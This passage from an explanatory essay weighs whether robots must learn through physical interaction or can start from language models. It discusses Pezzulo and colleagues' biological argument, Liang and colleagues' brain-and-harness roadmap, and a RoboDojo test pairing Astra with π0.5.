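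Starting from language has worked better than the biological argument would suggest. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares RT-2, which Google built on a multimodal language model, to GPT-3's arrival. Astra went further, even though its testers did no robot-specific retraining. Pezzulo and colleagues also cite theories that models built through action underlie even advanced mathematics. This may be true of people, but GPT-5.6 Sol does very well on written physics problems without ever having handled a physical object.

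Data from people is a weaker counterexample to learning by doing than it seems. Index, the collection behind Helix 2.5, shows people acting on objects, so the robot still learned from physical interaction, though not its own. Pezzulo and colleagues call training passive if someone other than the learner selects the data, which makes even teleoperated demonstrations passive. *π∗0.6* includes the closest thing to a test of active learning. When the researchers trained the robot on demonstrations and corrections but left out its own attempts, it folded fewer shirts per hour. This favours learning by doing, although the version with the robot's own attempts also had more data.

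A cleaner experiment would use two identical robots. One would choose its own actions, and the other would train on the same number of hours of recordings from a different robot. If active learning is essential, the first robot should do better with new objects, and its lead should persist as the hours increase. The lead should shrink if active learning is only a more efficient way to collect data. Another experiment could give one network the same text and the same robot experience in either order. Pezzulo and colleagues' account implies that the network that acted first would better understand words such as "fragile" or "stuck", whose meaning depends on handling things. If the order made no difference, the order found in nature would probably be an accident of evolution. Pezzulo and colleagues are unsure which features of biological learning are essential, and allow that both routes may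 lead to similar representations of space.

### Separating reasoning from the body

In the same month, July 2026, Liang and colleagues published a roadmap for open-world robots that also centres on learning from interaction but proposes a very different design. The top level is an "embodied brain", a model that reasons about the physical world and outputs an intention, such as a cup standing upright on the shelf. A "physical harness" translates the intention into commands for a particular robot, checks the result, and stores what happened in a standard record called a Trace Card. Reliable records go back into training. Under this design, a new gripper would require a new adapter, but the reasoning would stay the same.

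Pezzulo and colleagues, by contrast, see perception as largely about affordances, the actions that a situation offers to a particular body. The same branch can be climbable for one animal and an obstacle to another. If a robot's understanding of a shelf depends on its reach and grip, its brain cannot be entirely separate from its body. Liang and colleagues call their separation of brain and body a design hypothesis, to be tested by swapping tools and bodies.

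*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports an early test of part of a robot's ability to learn and adapt after training. In the test, which used RoboDojo, Astra served as the brain and π0.5 controlled the body.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Astra tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 million |
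| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 million |
| Astra reviews π0.5's movements, four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 million |
| Astra reviews movements and has studied demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 million |

When Astra only passed down an intention, the results were no better than without Astra. Astra helped only when it could see and change the movements themselves, which suggests that reasoning and control cannot be separated as cleanly as in the roadmap's diagrams. The test is not entirely fair to the roadmap, because the roadmap's harness would check results and report back, and the arrangement in the second row did neither. Other results in the study support some separation, since Astra did best when it gave directions and distances for the hand (18.1%) and worst when it had to set the joint angles itself (9.7%).

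The roadmap depends most on how accurately the harness distinguishes success from failure, because the robot will train on the attempts it marks as successes. Suppose a robot succeeds in half its attempts and the harness marks a fifth of the failures as successes. One in six of the attempts used for training would then be a failure, like the mug that only appeared to hang on its peg. Amin and colleagues dealt with this by having people judge every attempt, which is practical for a few hundred shirts but not for every chore in every home.
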